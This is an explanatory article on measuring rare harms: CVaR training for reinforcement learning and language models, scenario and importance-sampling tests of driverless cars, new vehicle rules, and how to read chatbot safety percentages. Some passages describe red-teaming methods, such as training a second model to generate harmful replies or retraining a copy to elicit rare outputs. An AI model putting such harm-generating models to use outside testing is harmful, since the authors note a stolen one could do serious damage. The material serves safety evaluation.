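The left sum covers only the worst runs. The right sum covers the steps of one run, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in θ that raises the log of this probability fastest. Since R − v is never positive, the update moves θ in the opposite direction.

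When training for CVaR, a developer must subtract exactly the threshold v from the returns, because a change in the policy also changes which runs fall in the tail. When training for the average, subtracting any constant leaves the result unbiased. Tamar and colleagues show that without subtracting v, the CVaR estimate stays wrong however many runs the developer collects, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

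They tried the method on Tetris, where clearing four lines at once scored sixteen times as much as clearing one. A policy trained for CVaR at 5% had a lower average score than one trained for the average, but it did better in its worst games. It was less likely to leave deep gaps in the pile of blocks, which can lead to a high score when a piece fills them but bring the pile closer to the top.

The same calculation can be used to keep CVaR within a limit. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) gives two algorithms that search for the policy with the best average result within that limit.

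### Wasted runs and invisible successes

This way of training discards most of its data. With 200 runs per update and α = 1%, only two runs affect each update. In that setting, Tamar and colleagues made training more than twice as fast with *importance sampling*, which produces bad luck more often than it occurs and gives those runs less weight to compensate.

Discarding the better runs can also prevent the system from learning what works. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it with a maze. The system earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 points.

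The guard reduces the return by 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average. This is less than the loss from the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the higher expected return. But the size of the penalty varies widely. It follows an exponential distribution, so the penalty averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of runs through the zone. The long path is therefore better by CVaR at 5%.

Standard CVaR training never taught the system to take the long path. At times the system took it in up to half of its runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%, so the method discarded them. In most updates, the worst runs were those in which the system wandered until it had lost 32 points, without meeting a guard or reaching the target. These runs all had the same return, so R − v was zero for each and the policy didn't change.

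More runs per update would not have solved the problem. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of a policy's runs share the same lowest return, training with α = 5% and 400 runs per update has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping this plateau within a million updates. The bound shrinks as the number of runs per update grows.

They solved it by combining two changes. Training starts with α at 100%, which is the plain average, and lowers it gradually, so the system learns from its successes early on. Meanwhile, the simulator makes bad conditions more common, for example by posting the guard more often. The system learned the long path only with both changes. Without the harsher conditions it settled on the short path, and without the gradual change in α it stayed stuck.

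In another test, a simulated car had to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The combined method reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of runs by 28%. Standard CVaR training did worse on this measure than training for the average. The combined method requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a real road.

Other methods avoid discarding runs. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes one that caps every return at the threshold and maximises the average of the capped returns. The system can then learn from successful runs how to reach the threshold, but it gets no extra reward for exceeding it. Luo and Delage's own method adds a separate estimate of the tail percentiles, which it can update from every run.

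A language model's bad replies become harder to find as training makes them rarer. Finding a one-in-a-million reply takes about a million samples on average, yet users would receive it about 1,000 times in a billion messages. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes training a second model to produce bad replies and then making the main model less likely to give them.

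In a small test, Zhao and colleagues had a model continue the words "This man is a" with at most two more tokens (words or parts of words), so they could calculate the exact probability of a bad continuation, usually a swear word. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. Their method reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward. On a more realistic mix of prompts, it also gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad replies for the same number of samples. However, each update takes about twice as many samples, and the second model learns to be harmful. They warn that a capable version of that model could do serious damage if somebody stole or leaked it.

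### Plans that look wrong halfway through

A plan with the best CVaR at the start of a run may no longer have the best CVaR partway through. Suppose a storm begins on 10% of a robotaxi's trips, and trips without a storm have no loss. In a storm, the car can stop and wait, which always results in a loss of 20. Or it can drive on, with a 90% chance of a loss of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 50.

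| | Wait | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in a storm | 20 | 14 |
| CVaR at 10%, calculated before the trip | 20 | 14 |
| CVaR at 10%, calculated once the storm has begun | 20 | 50 |

Before the trip, the worst 10% of outcomes are the stormy ones, so CVaR is the average loss in a storm, and driving on looks better. Once the storm has begun, the worst 10% of the remaining possible outcomes is the loss of 50, so waiting looks better. The car would abandon its plan even though the plan already allowed for a storm.

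One remedy is to adjust α along the way so that the system sticks to its original plan, as *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) explains with a similar example. When the storm begins, α rises from 10% to 100%, because every stormy trip is already among the worst 10% of trips.

In longer tasks, the system can do the same by tracking its accumulated loss. If the threshold for the tail is 30 and the car has already lost 25, only further loss above 5 counts. For a fixed threshold, minimising the average of this excess is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The drawback is that two cars in the same street and the same storm may behave differently because one of them lost more earlier in its trip.

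The alternative is to apply CVaR at every step. The car then plans from the start to wait out any storm, and it keeps to that plan when a storm arrives. But its average loss per trip rises from 1.4 to 2. The caution also compounds, because the worst 10% of the worst 10% is only 1% of cases, and after six steps the calculation can depend on a one-in-a-million event. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, this method accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that this measure is harder to interpret than CVaR over whole trips.

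Consistency is also weak evidence that a plan is good. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, an analyst can take a given plan and construct step-by-step measures by which it remains the best choice throughout.

Many researchers accept the inconsistency in practice. Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris policy that did not use the score so far, although the best CVaR policy might have depended on it, and their policy still played sensibly.

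### Experiments from 2026

In February 2026, Keswani and colleagues tested a CVaR constraint on ten simulated robot tasks, with penalties for speeding, collisions and entering unsafe areas. Their method, Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic, predicts the whole distribution of future penalties and assigns a weight to the largest ones. The weight rises when the CVaR of recent runs is above a limit and falls when it is below.

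Compared with five other methods, the method had the lowest average cost in seven of the ten tasks, including one tie. In four of the ten, it had the highest return of any method that kept its average cost within the limit. In the other six, at least one other method stayed within the limit and had a higher return. On the CarCircle task, for example, the method had a 21% lower cost than the other method with the highest return, but also a 38% lower return.

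On PointCircle, the CVaR method's caution brought no visible benefit. It earned 46.74 with an average cost of 19.17, while a method that capped only the expected cost earned 69.57 with an average cost of 4.02. The main comparison reports average costs rather than CVaR, so it doesn't directly show how well the method controlled the tail. In a separate driving simulation, no method met the very strict limit, although the CVaR method had the lowest average cost.

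Training language models involves a similar choice of constraint. Safe RLHF uses people's comparisons of replies to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. It then trains the language model to maximise its average helpfulness score while capping its average harm score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this cap with a constraint on the whole distribution of harm scores. Its method compares the new model's harm scores with those of a reference model at each percentile, and requires the improvements to add up to a set amount.

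This constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any percentiles that got worse, so a model can meet it even if its worst replies get much worse. Suppose 99% of replies improved by 11 points while the worst 1% got worse by 500. The total would be 0.99 × 11 ≈ 10.9, enough to meet the requirement of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. Their guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no percentile gets worse. They also tested versions that give the worst percentiles more weight, including a CVaR version that counts only the tail.

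The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters and used the harm-scoring model to judge its replies to new prompts. The share of replies rated safe rose from 55% before this training to 93% with Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR version. The version that weighted all percentiles equally reached 92%, so the gain over Safe RLHF seems to come from giving more weight to the most harmful replies.

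The CVaR version's replies did worse than Safe RLHF's in helpfulness comparisons and had a higher average cost. The CVaR version can give more safe replies and still have a higher average cost because its training doesn't reward making a safe reply even safer. When GPT-4o mini compared the two models' replies to harmful requests from a different test, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

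In September, Liu and colleagues tested a language model whose users can set α themselves. The model receives α along with the prompt and practises with values from 10% to 90%. For comparison, they trained separate models for a single fixed α. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and another was to avoid harmful replies. These are the scores for their smallest model, with higher scores better:

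| Training | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed α = 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable α | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On film reviews, training for the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% more than doubled the score in the tail but lowered the broader score from 0.89 to 0.79. That loss is uncertain, since the review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. On harmlessness there was no trade-off, because the more cautious model did better on both measures. (The worst 80% is close to an average but leaves out the best fifth of replies.)

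The adjustable model did almost as well as a model trained specifically for the α used in the test. On the worst 20% of harmlessness scores, the adjustable model had 8.54 and the specialised model had 8.58. A separate AI judge preferred the specialised model's replies in 56.4% of comparisons at that setting.

### Unlucky replies and unlucky users

These experiments differ in how they define the tail. Keswani and colleagues use the worst runs of a simulated robot. Chittepu and colleagues pool the replies to all prompts and take the worst, while Liu and colleagues take the worst replies to each prompt and then average over prompts. None of them focuses on the users with the worst outcomes, so their methods could make a language model worse for a particular group.

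Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users write in a regional dialect, all users send the same number of messages, and each harmful reply has a loss of 10. Model X gives every user a harmful reply one time in ten. Model Y always gives dialect users a harmful reply and never gives one to anyone else.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at 10% for each prompt, averaged over prompts | 10 | 0.5 |
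| CVaR at 10% over all replies | 10 | 5 |
| CVaR at 5% over users' average losses | 1 | 10 |

Model Y scores better on the plain average and on both measures based on replies, although it makes dialect users ten times as likely to receive a harmful reply. Measuring the worst replies to each prompt helps protect people who might, by chance, get one of the model's worse replies. It does not help dialect users of model Y, because every reply they could get is harmful.

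The problem is visible only in the tail of the distribution over users. To optimize for that tail, a developer would have to link conversations from the same user or identify the dialect, which could raise privacy concerns. As with any CVaR over situations, the tail fraction α must also be no larger than the group's share.

### When the cost model misses the harm

A simulator can count a robot's collisions, but a language model's developers usually have to train a second model to estimate harm. Rare kinds of harm are likely to be rare in the second model's training data too, so its estimates may be least reliable in the cases that matter most for CVaR.

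If the cost model rates a dangerous medical answer as harmless, the answer never enters the tail, and CVaR training does nothing to prevent it. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, the cost model detects nine-tenths of them, and training eliminates all of those. The rate of harm measured by the cost model falls to zero, but the true rate is still 0.1%. Training could even make the undetected harmful replies more common, since it favours replies with a low estimated cost, even when the estimate is wrong.

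In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, the cost model that rated 97% of replies safe had also guided the training, so the figure is not an independent measure of safety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement, which is partly why they also used a separate AI judge. Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as bad only if its score was very low. This avoided many false alarms, but they acknowledge that it also missed some bad replies.

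Keswani and colleagues guard against a related error: their robots' predictions may underestimate the worst outcomes. Their method therefore sets the penalty for harm according to what happened in recent runs. This helps only if those runs include the rare event. If a disaster happens once in 1,000 runs and the method looks back over 100, there is about a 90% chance that it finds no disaster. The penalty then falls, even though the policy is as dangerous as before.

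## Testing chosen scenarios

Testing that relies on disasters occurring by chance can easily miss one that happens once in 1,000 runs. In scenario-based testing, the tester deliberately creates the dangerous situation and can repeat it.

### What a scenario test measures

A *scenario* describes a situation, such as another car cutting in ahead. Its *parameters* are the quantities that vary between cases, such as speeds and distances, and a *pass criterion* defines which outcomes are acceptable. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a cut-in by two parameters, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to cut in. The other car then holds its speed. The automated car passes if it avoids a collision in every case the testers choose.

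The speed difference and the gap between the cars determine how hard a case is. If the car ahead is slower by v and the gap is d, the car behind has to decelerate at v²/2d or more. With a gap of 20 metres and a difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it has to decelerate at 100/40 = 2.5 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking. If it takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and the required deceleration doubles to 5, which is hard braking. With a gap of 5 metres, even a car that reacted instantly would have to decelerate at 10, about the limit of a car's grip on a dry road. Liu and colleagues sort cases by the braking they require, and leave out those that need almost no response and those in which no car could avoid a crash.

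A system's total risk is the sum over all the scenarios it meets:

R = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per million miles, pᵢ is the probability that the system fails when it does, and sᵢ is the average loss from a failure. These are invented figures for a car that meets only three scenarios:

| Scenario | Times per million miles | Failure probability | Loss per failure | Loss per million miles |
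|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 200 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Another car cuts in | 50 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.20 |
| Child runs out from behind a van | 0.001 | 50% | 100 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.45 |

The car meets the running child once in a billion miles and hits the child half the time, so a fleet would drive two billion miles, on average, before the fault caused a crash. A tester who runs the scenario 20 times will see about ten failures in an afternoon.

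But the tester would see the same ten failures if children ran out a hundred times as often. The loss from that scenario would then be 5 per million miles instead of 0.05, and the total would be 5.4, twelve times as high. A scenario test measures the probability of failure in a situation regardless of how often that situation occurs. It can therefore reveal a rare failure, but it can't give the total risk without separate data on how often each situation occurs.

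### Where scenarios come from

Crash records are an obvious source of test scenarios. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose 14 scenarios that match 71.5% of crashes in the kind of urban driving they studied. More than a quarter of those crashes therefore have no matching test, and crash records can't show mistakes that only software makes.

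Experts can fill some gaps by working through combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's engineers do this and discard combinations that could not lead to a conflict. The engineers also use driving logs. When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburb of Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, they found in its logs eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. They added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

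Even this library had large gaps. Before the launch, Waymo reviewed 419 events from road tests. In each one, a human test driver had taken over, and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided with a road user who behaved unexpectedly. The library had no scenario for 106 of the events (25%). In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated. Waymo then added scenarios for the missing events.

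Software can also search for failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial driverless truck's planning software as another vehicle cut in, adding errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. By the rule of three, this shows only that the crash probability under those conditions was below about 0.15%.

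One search method used reinforcement learning to find errors that cause crashes, and 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a crash. Warner and colleagues warn that this method tends to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly, so its hundreds of crashes may reveal fewer distinct faults than the number suggests. Another method caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but with far more plausible errors. Four of those crashes were physically unavoidable by the end, and the researchers blamed the planner for the other five. Because both methods searched for failures, neither method's results show how often the system would crash in ordinary use.

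### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

Waymo tests whether its software avoids crashes at least as well as a computer model of an attentive human driver when another road user does something dangerous. Researchers fitted the model's reaction times to recordings of real drivers. The modeled driver is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the hazard. Nobody drives like that all the time, so the model is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. Waymo makes the standard even stricter in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists.

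For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. It divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict and the other party involved. In every group, the software had to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and probable serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met this standard, though they don't give the results for each group.

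Judging each group separately keeps good results with other cars from making up for bad ones with pedestrians. But the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so Waymo can't use the results to estimate a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues say Waymo doesn't try to. The tests also leave out sensor failures and the chance that a third car runs into the Waymo after it brakes hard. The second omission matters because front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes on the road.

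Waymo has also put its software into reconstructions of real crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, used 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations:

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | No real change |
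|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

These figures don't mean that Waymo would prevent 82% or more of all deaths. Human drivers had failed to avoid every crash in the sample, so the simulations can show crashes the software would prevent but not new ones it would cause in situations people handle easily. Many sober, law-abiding people in the place of the driver who started the crash would probably have avoided it too. Scanlon and colleagues add that they had to rebuild the crashes from police reports alone, and that the software might perform differently from one run to the next.

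In a later study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues made a harder comparison, between Waymo's software and the attentive-driver model in 16 conflicts from the reconstructions. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The model entered each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison measures only the reaction to danger and excludes any benefit from approaching more carefully. A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, but the software's injury risk was not higher than the model's in any of the conflicts.

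### A reasonable driver, crash by crash

Koopman and Widen have proposed a legal standard based on a similar imaginary driver. When an automated vehicle causes a loss, a court would decide what an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have done in the same situation. The maker's liability for the vehicle's driving would depend on whether the vehicle did at least as much to reduce the risk as that driver would have, not on the fleet's overall record.

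Waymo compares total crashes within each group of scenarios, whereas Koopman and Widen would compare individual crashes. Suppose that in a group of 300 scenarios, the model crashes in 40 and the software crashes in 30, including 12 in which the model avoids a crash. The software passes Waymo's test, but under Koopman and Widen's standard, Waymo would be liable for any of those 12 crashes that happened on the road.

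Kusano and colleagues say it isn't feasible to beat their driver model in every scenario. The model is scored on whichever works best out of braking, swerving left and swerving right, while a real driver has to pick one. This is a good objection to using their model in court, but a court could instead assume a driver who has to choose.

Under this standard, as under the benchmark that Koopman expects the public to use, the maker gets no credit for the crashes its cars prevent. But liability lets the cars keep running and preventing other crashes while the company pays for the 12, and the payments give it a reason to fix the fault. Human drivers with excellent records are also liable when they drive carelessly.

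The standard also works for a single victim, without any data on exposure. In the Cruise crash, even a reasonable driver might have hit the pedestrian thrown into the car's path. But that driver would not have set off again without finding out where she was. The standard's main weakness is that a court can apply it only after somebody has suffered a loss.

### Importance sampling

A tester who knows how often situations occur can use simulation to estimate the total crash rate as well. Suppose a car crashes in one simulated run in a million. After n runs, the standard error of the estimated crash probability p, as a fraction of p, is

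√((1 − p)/(np))

Getting this down to 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would include about 100 crashes.

Importance sampling, which makes unlucky events more common during training, can also cut the number of test runs. Suppose the car crashes only when another driver runs a red light and a parked truck hides that driver. The first happens in 1 run in 10,000 and the second, independently, in 1 run in 100, so both happen in one run in a million. If the tester programs a red-light runner into half of the runs and a truck into a fifth, the car crashes in 10% of them.

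To correct for this, each run x gets a weight

W(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

where P(x) is its probability in real traffic and Q(x) is its probability in the test. For a crash, W = (0.0001/0.5) × (0.01/0.2) = 0.00001. In 900 runs the tester would see about 90 crashes, which count as 90 × 0.00001 = 0.0009 real ones. Dividing by 900 gives one in a million, the correct rate. Putting 0.1 into the formula for the standard error in place of p shows that 900 runs are enough for a 10% error.

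This sampler is ideal because every crash has the same weight. In practice the weights vary, so a few crashes can dominate the estimate and the tester needs more runs.

The bigger danger is a type of failure that the sampler doesn't make more common. Suppose the car also fails to see a person lying in the road, and this causes one more crash per million runs. The true rate is now two in a million. If the test leaves that event at its natural frequency, there is a 99.9% chance that it never happens in 900 runs. The tester would then report one in a million with an error of about 10%, and would have no sign in the results that half the risk was missing. If the crash did occur, it would have a weight of around 1, and the estimate would jump to hundreds of times the true rate.

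A tester can limit such jumps by drawing a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic. Q(x) is then at least a tenth of P(x), so no weight can exceed 10. But those 90 ordinary runs still have almost no chance of including the missing failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this problem in a mathematical example with three separate regions of failure. A sampler that concentrated its runs too narrowly missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper's method spread its runs more widely, which helped it reach the failures.

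### From simulated highways to language models

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues showed in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that importance sampling could work in realistic simulated traffic. They trained the surrounding vehicles to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at well-chosen moments. On 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from 1.58 per ten million tests to 3.21 per thousand. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the one from ordinary simulation, and reaching the same precision took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

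Crashes became about 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100. With equal weights, about 9,000 tests would have been enough, so the uneven weights increased the number needed roughly tenfold. Another version of the training, in which the vehicles learned only from the manoeuvres they currently favoured, also produced more and more crashes but underestimated the true crash rate. A high number of crashes therefore doesn't prove that a sampler works.

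By 2025, the Michigan group behind that work could test whole simulated trips through city traffic. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It passed only 6 of their 14 listed scenarios according to the paper's abstract, or 8 according to the main text. The simulated traffic also exposed faults that the listed scenarios didn't cover, such as unexpected stops at some roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

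Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that companies already use similar methods but struggle when a scenario has many parameters. Two parameters with ten values each give 100 cases, while ten such parameters give ten billion.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. They retrain a copy of the model until it often produces a chosen rare output. They then weight each of the copy's outputs by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. In their simplest tests, on outputs rarer than one in ten million, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

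The weights are harder to control for language models than for cars, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. A ratio of just 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 14,000. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, the estimates for these very rare outputs were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth in 95% of repetitions. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one, but not to determine which of two similar models is safer. The method starts from a given prompt, so it can't find a dangerous prompt that nobody has tried.

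### What a pass can miss

Passing a simulated test is only meaningful if the simulator is accurate. Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track, with soft dummies for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any error is on the cautious side. This check is sensible, but it covers only targets that a car can safely hit. Waymo can't check simulated high-speed crashes between two cars this way, although such crashes are among the deadliest.

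Importance sampling also requires realistic simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues make their simulated drivers overlook nearby vehicles at random, then adjust how often they do so until the mix of crash types resembles real statistics. If red-light running were still half as common in the simulation as on the road, the estimate for crashes it causes would be about half what it should be.

A test can also include the right scenario and still miss the fault. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but then moved off too soon, so they would have passed a test that ended when they stopped.

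Developers can also tune a system to the tests. Suppose a car fails in 10% of all possible cut-ins, including five of the 50 in a fixed test. If engineers correct only those five, the car will pass all 50 and still fail in nearly 10% of cut-ins. It would then have a 96% chance of failing at least one of 30 new cases drawn at random and kept secret until the test. Keeping its scenarios fixed makes it easier for Waymo to compare one software release with the next. Developers could use a fixed set for that comparison and a secret set to detect tuning.

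Finally, a pass rate is an average, and the person who writes the list of scenarios decides how much each kind of case counts. A car that passes 90 easy cases and fails 10 hard ones has a pass rate of 90%. Adding 100 more easy cases that it passes raises the rate to 95% without any change to the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only 4 were distinct, while the other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect the driving.

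Comparing the car with a model driver on the same cases removes some of this arbitrariness, because easy cases add no failures for either. But if the car does better than the model driver at low speeds and worse at high speeds, the result for the group still depends on how many cases of each kind it contains.

### What vehicle rules require

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two texts. One is a global technical regulation that China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan drafted together, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). The other, provisionally numbered UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it isn't yet in force.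 A United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives those countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected.

The global technical regulation requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also have a safety management system, present a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the two texts said the texts rely more on these processes than on strict tests with pass marks. This avoids developers tuning their systems to a known list of tests, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever assesses the manufacturer's argument. China's mandatory national standard, now awaiting approval, goes further towards fixed tests by including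 standardised test scenarios.

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios". Approvals were limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year until March 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h.

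The EU does list scenarios for these cars. In one, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The car must stop before reaching the object. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios.

The test object has to represent the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. Read literally, this rule would let a carmaker whose system cannot detect toddlers test it with a larger dummy. Another clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so an authority that noticed the gap could insist on a smaller dummy.

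The UN rules also require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. How to assess this is still unsettled. An agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs lists assessments against a "competent and careful driver" as a topic for a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

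## Small percentages in chatbot safety reports

Carmakers usually measure exposure in miles. Chatbot companies can measure it in messages, conversations or users, and the same harm can look rare or common depending on which they choose.

The percentage of messages that get a harmful reply doesn't show how many users receive one. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to one message in 10,000, or 0.01%, and each user sends 100 messages a week. If the harmful replies occur at random, about 1% of users get at least one in a week (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰), and about 41% get at least one in a year of 5,200 messages. If the same number of harmful replies all go to users who receive only harmful replies, they reach just 0.01% of users, each of whom gets 100 a week.

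A rate per message can also fall because the mix of messages changes. If people start sending twice as many messages, and all the extra ones are harmless questions about computer code, the rate of harmful replies per message halves. Nobody is safer, because the same share of users still get a harmful reply.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, the maker of ChatGPT estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

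| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

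In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu writes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Based on that figure, about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users by June 2026. That number shouldn't be multiplied by 0.15%, the share of users who showed signs of suicidal planning, because that share is weekly and the user count is monthly. The weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly share, which could range from 0.15% of users, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people did each week.

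These figures count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some. To estimate the harm, an analyst would need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to such people and what happens to them afterwards.

OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards had become 65% less common, but it did not publish a failure rate for ordinary use. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. A reply can fall short of the company's standards without harming anyone.

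### Deliberately hard conversations

OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce a bad reply. On more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the new GPT-5 version's replies as meeting the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version.

Like scenario testing for cars, this saves a lot of effort. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, a tester would have to collect about two million ordinary messages to find 1,000 relevant ones. If the model failed on 1% of those, the tester would see only ten failures. A thousand hard conversations with a 9% failure rate produce about 90 failures, which is enough to compare one version of the model with the next.

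OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic", so multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million users does not show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week. Suppose one in 100 real conversations about suicide is as hard as those in the test, and the model fails on 9% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 9% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.19%. In this example, the test's failure rate is almost 50 times the overall rate.

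Choosing conversations this way can also exaggerate progress. If testers pick conversations on which the old model failed, a new model that is no better overall will still do better on them, because it fails on different ones. OpenAI doesn't say how much its selection depended on the old model's mistakes, but its figures allow a rough check:

| Area | Old failure rate on hard tests | New failure rate on hard tests | Fall on hard tests | Estimated fall in real use |
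|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For suicide and self-harm, the two estimates of progress are nearly the same. In the other areas, failures decreased more in the tests than in real use. The method of selection could explain this difference, as could training that focused on the kinds of conversation in the tests.

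Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so whether a reply counts as a failure depends partly on who judges it.

### Missed cases and false alarms

To estimate how common these conversations are, OpenAI needs software that detects them. The software's *recall* is the share of real cases it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real cases. Making the software more sensitive usually raises recall and lowers precision.

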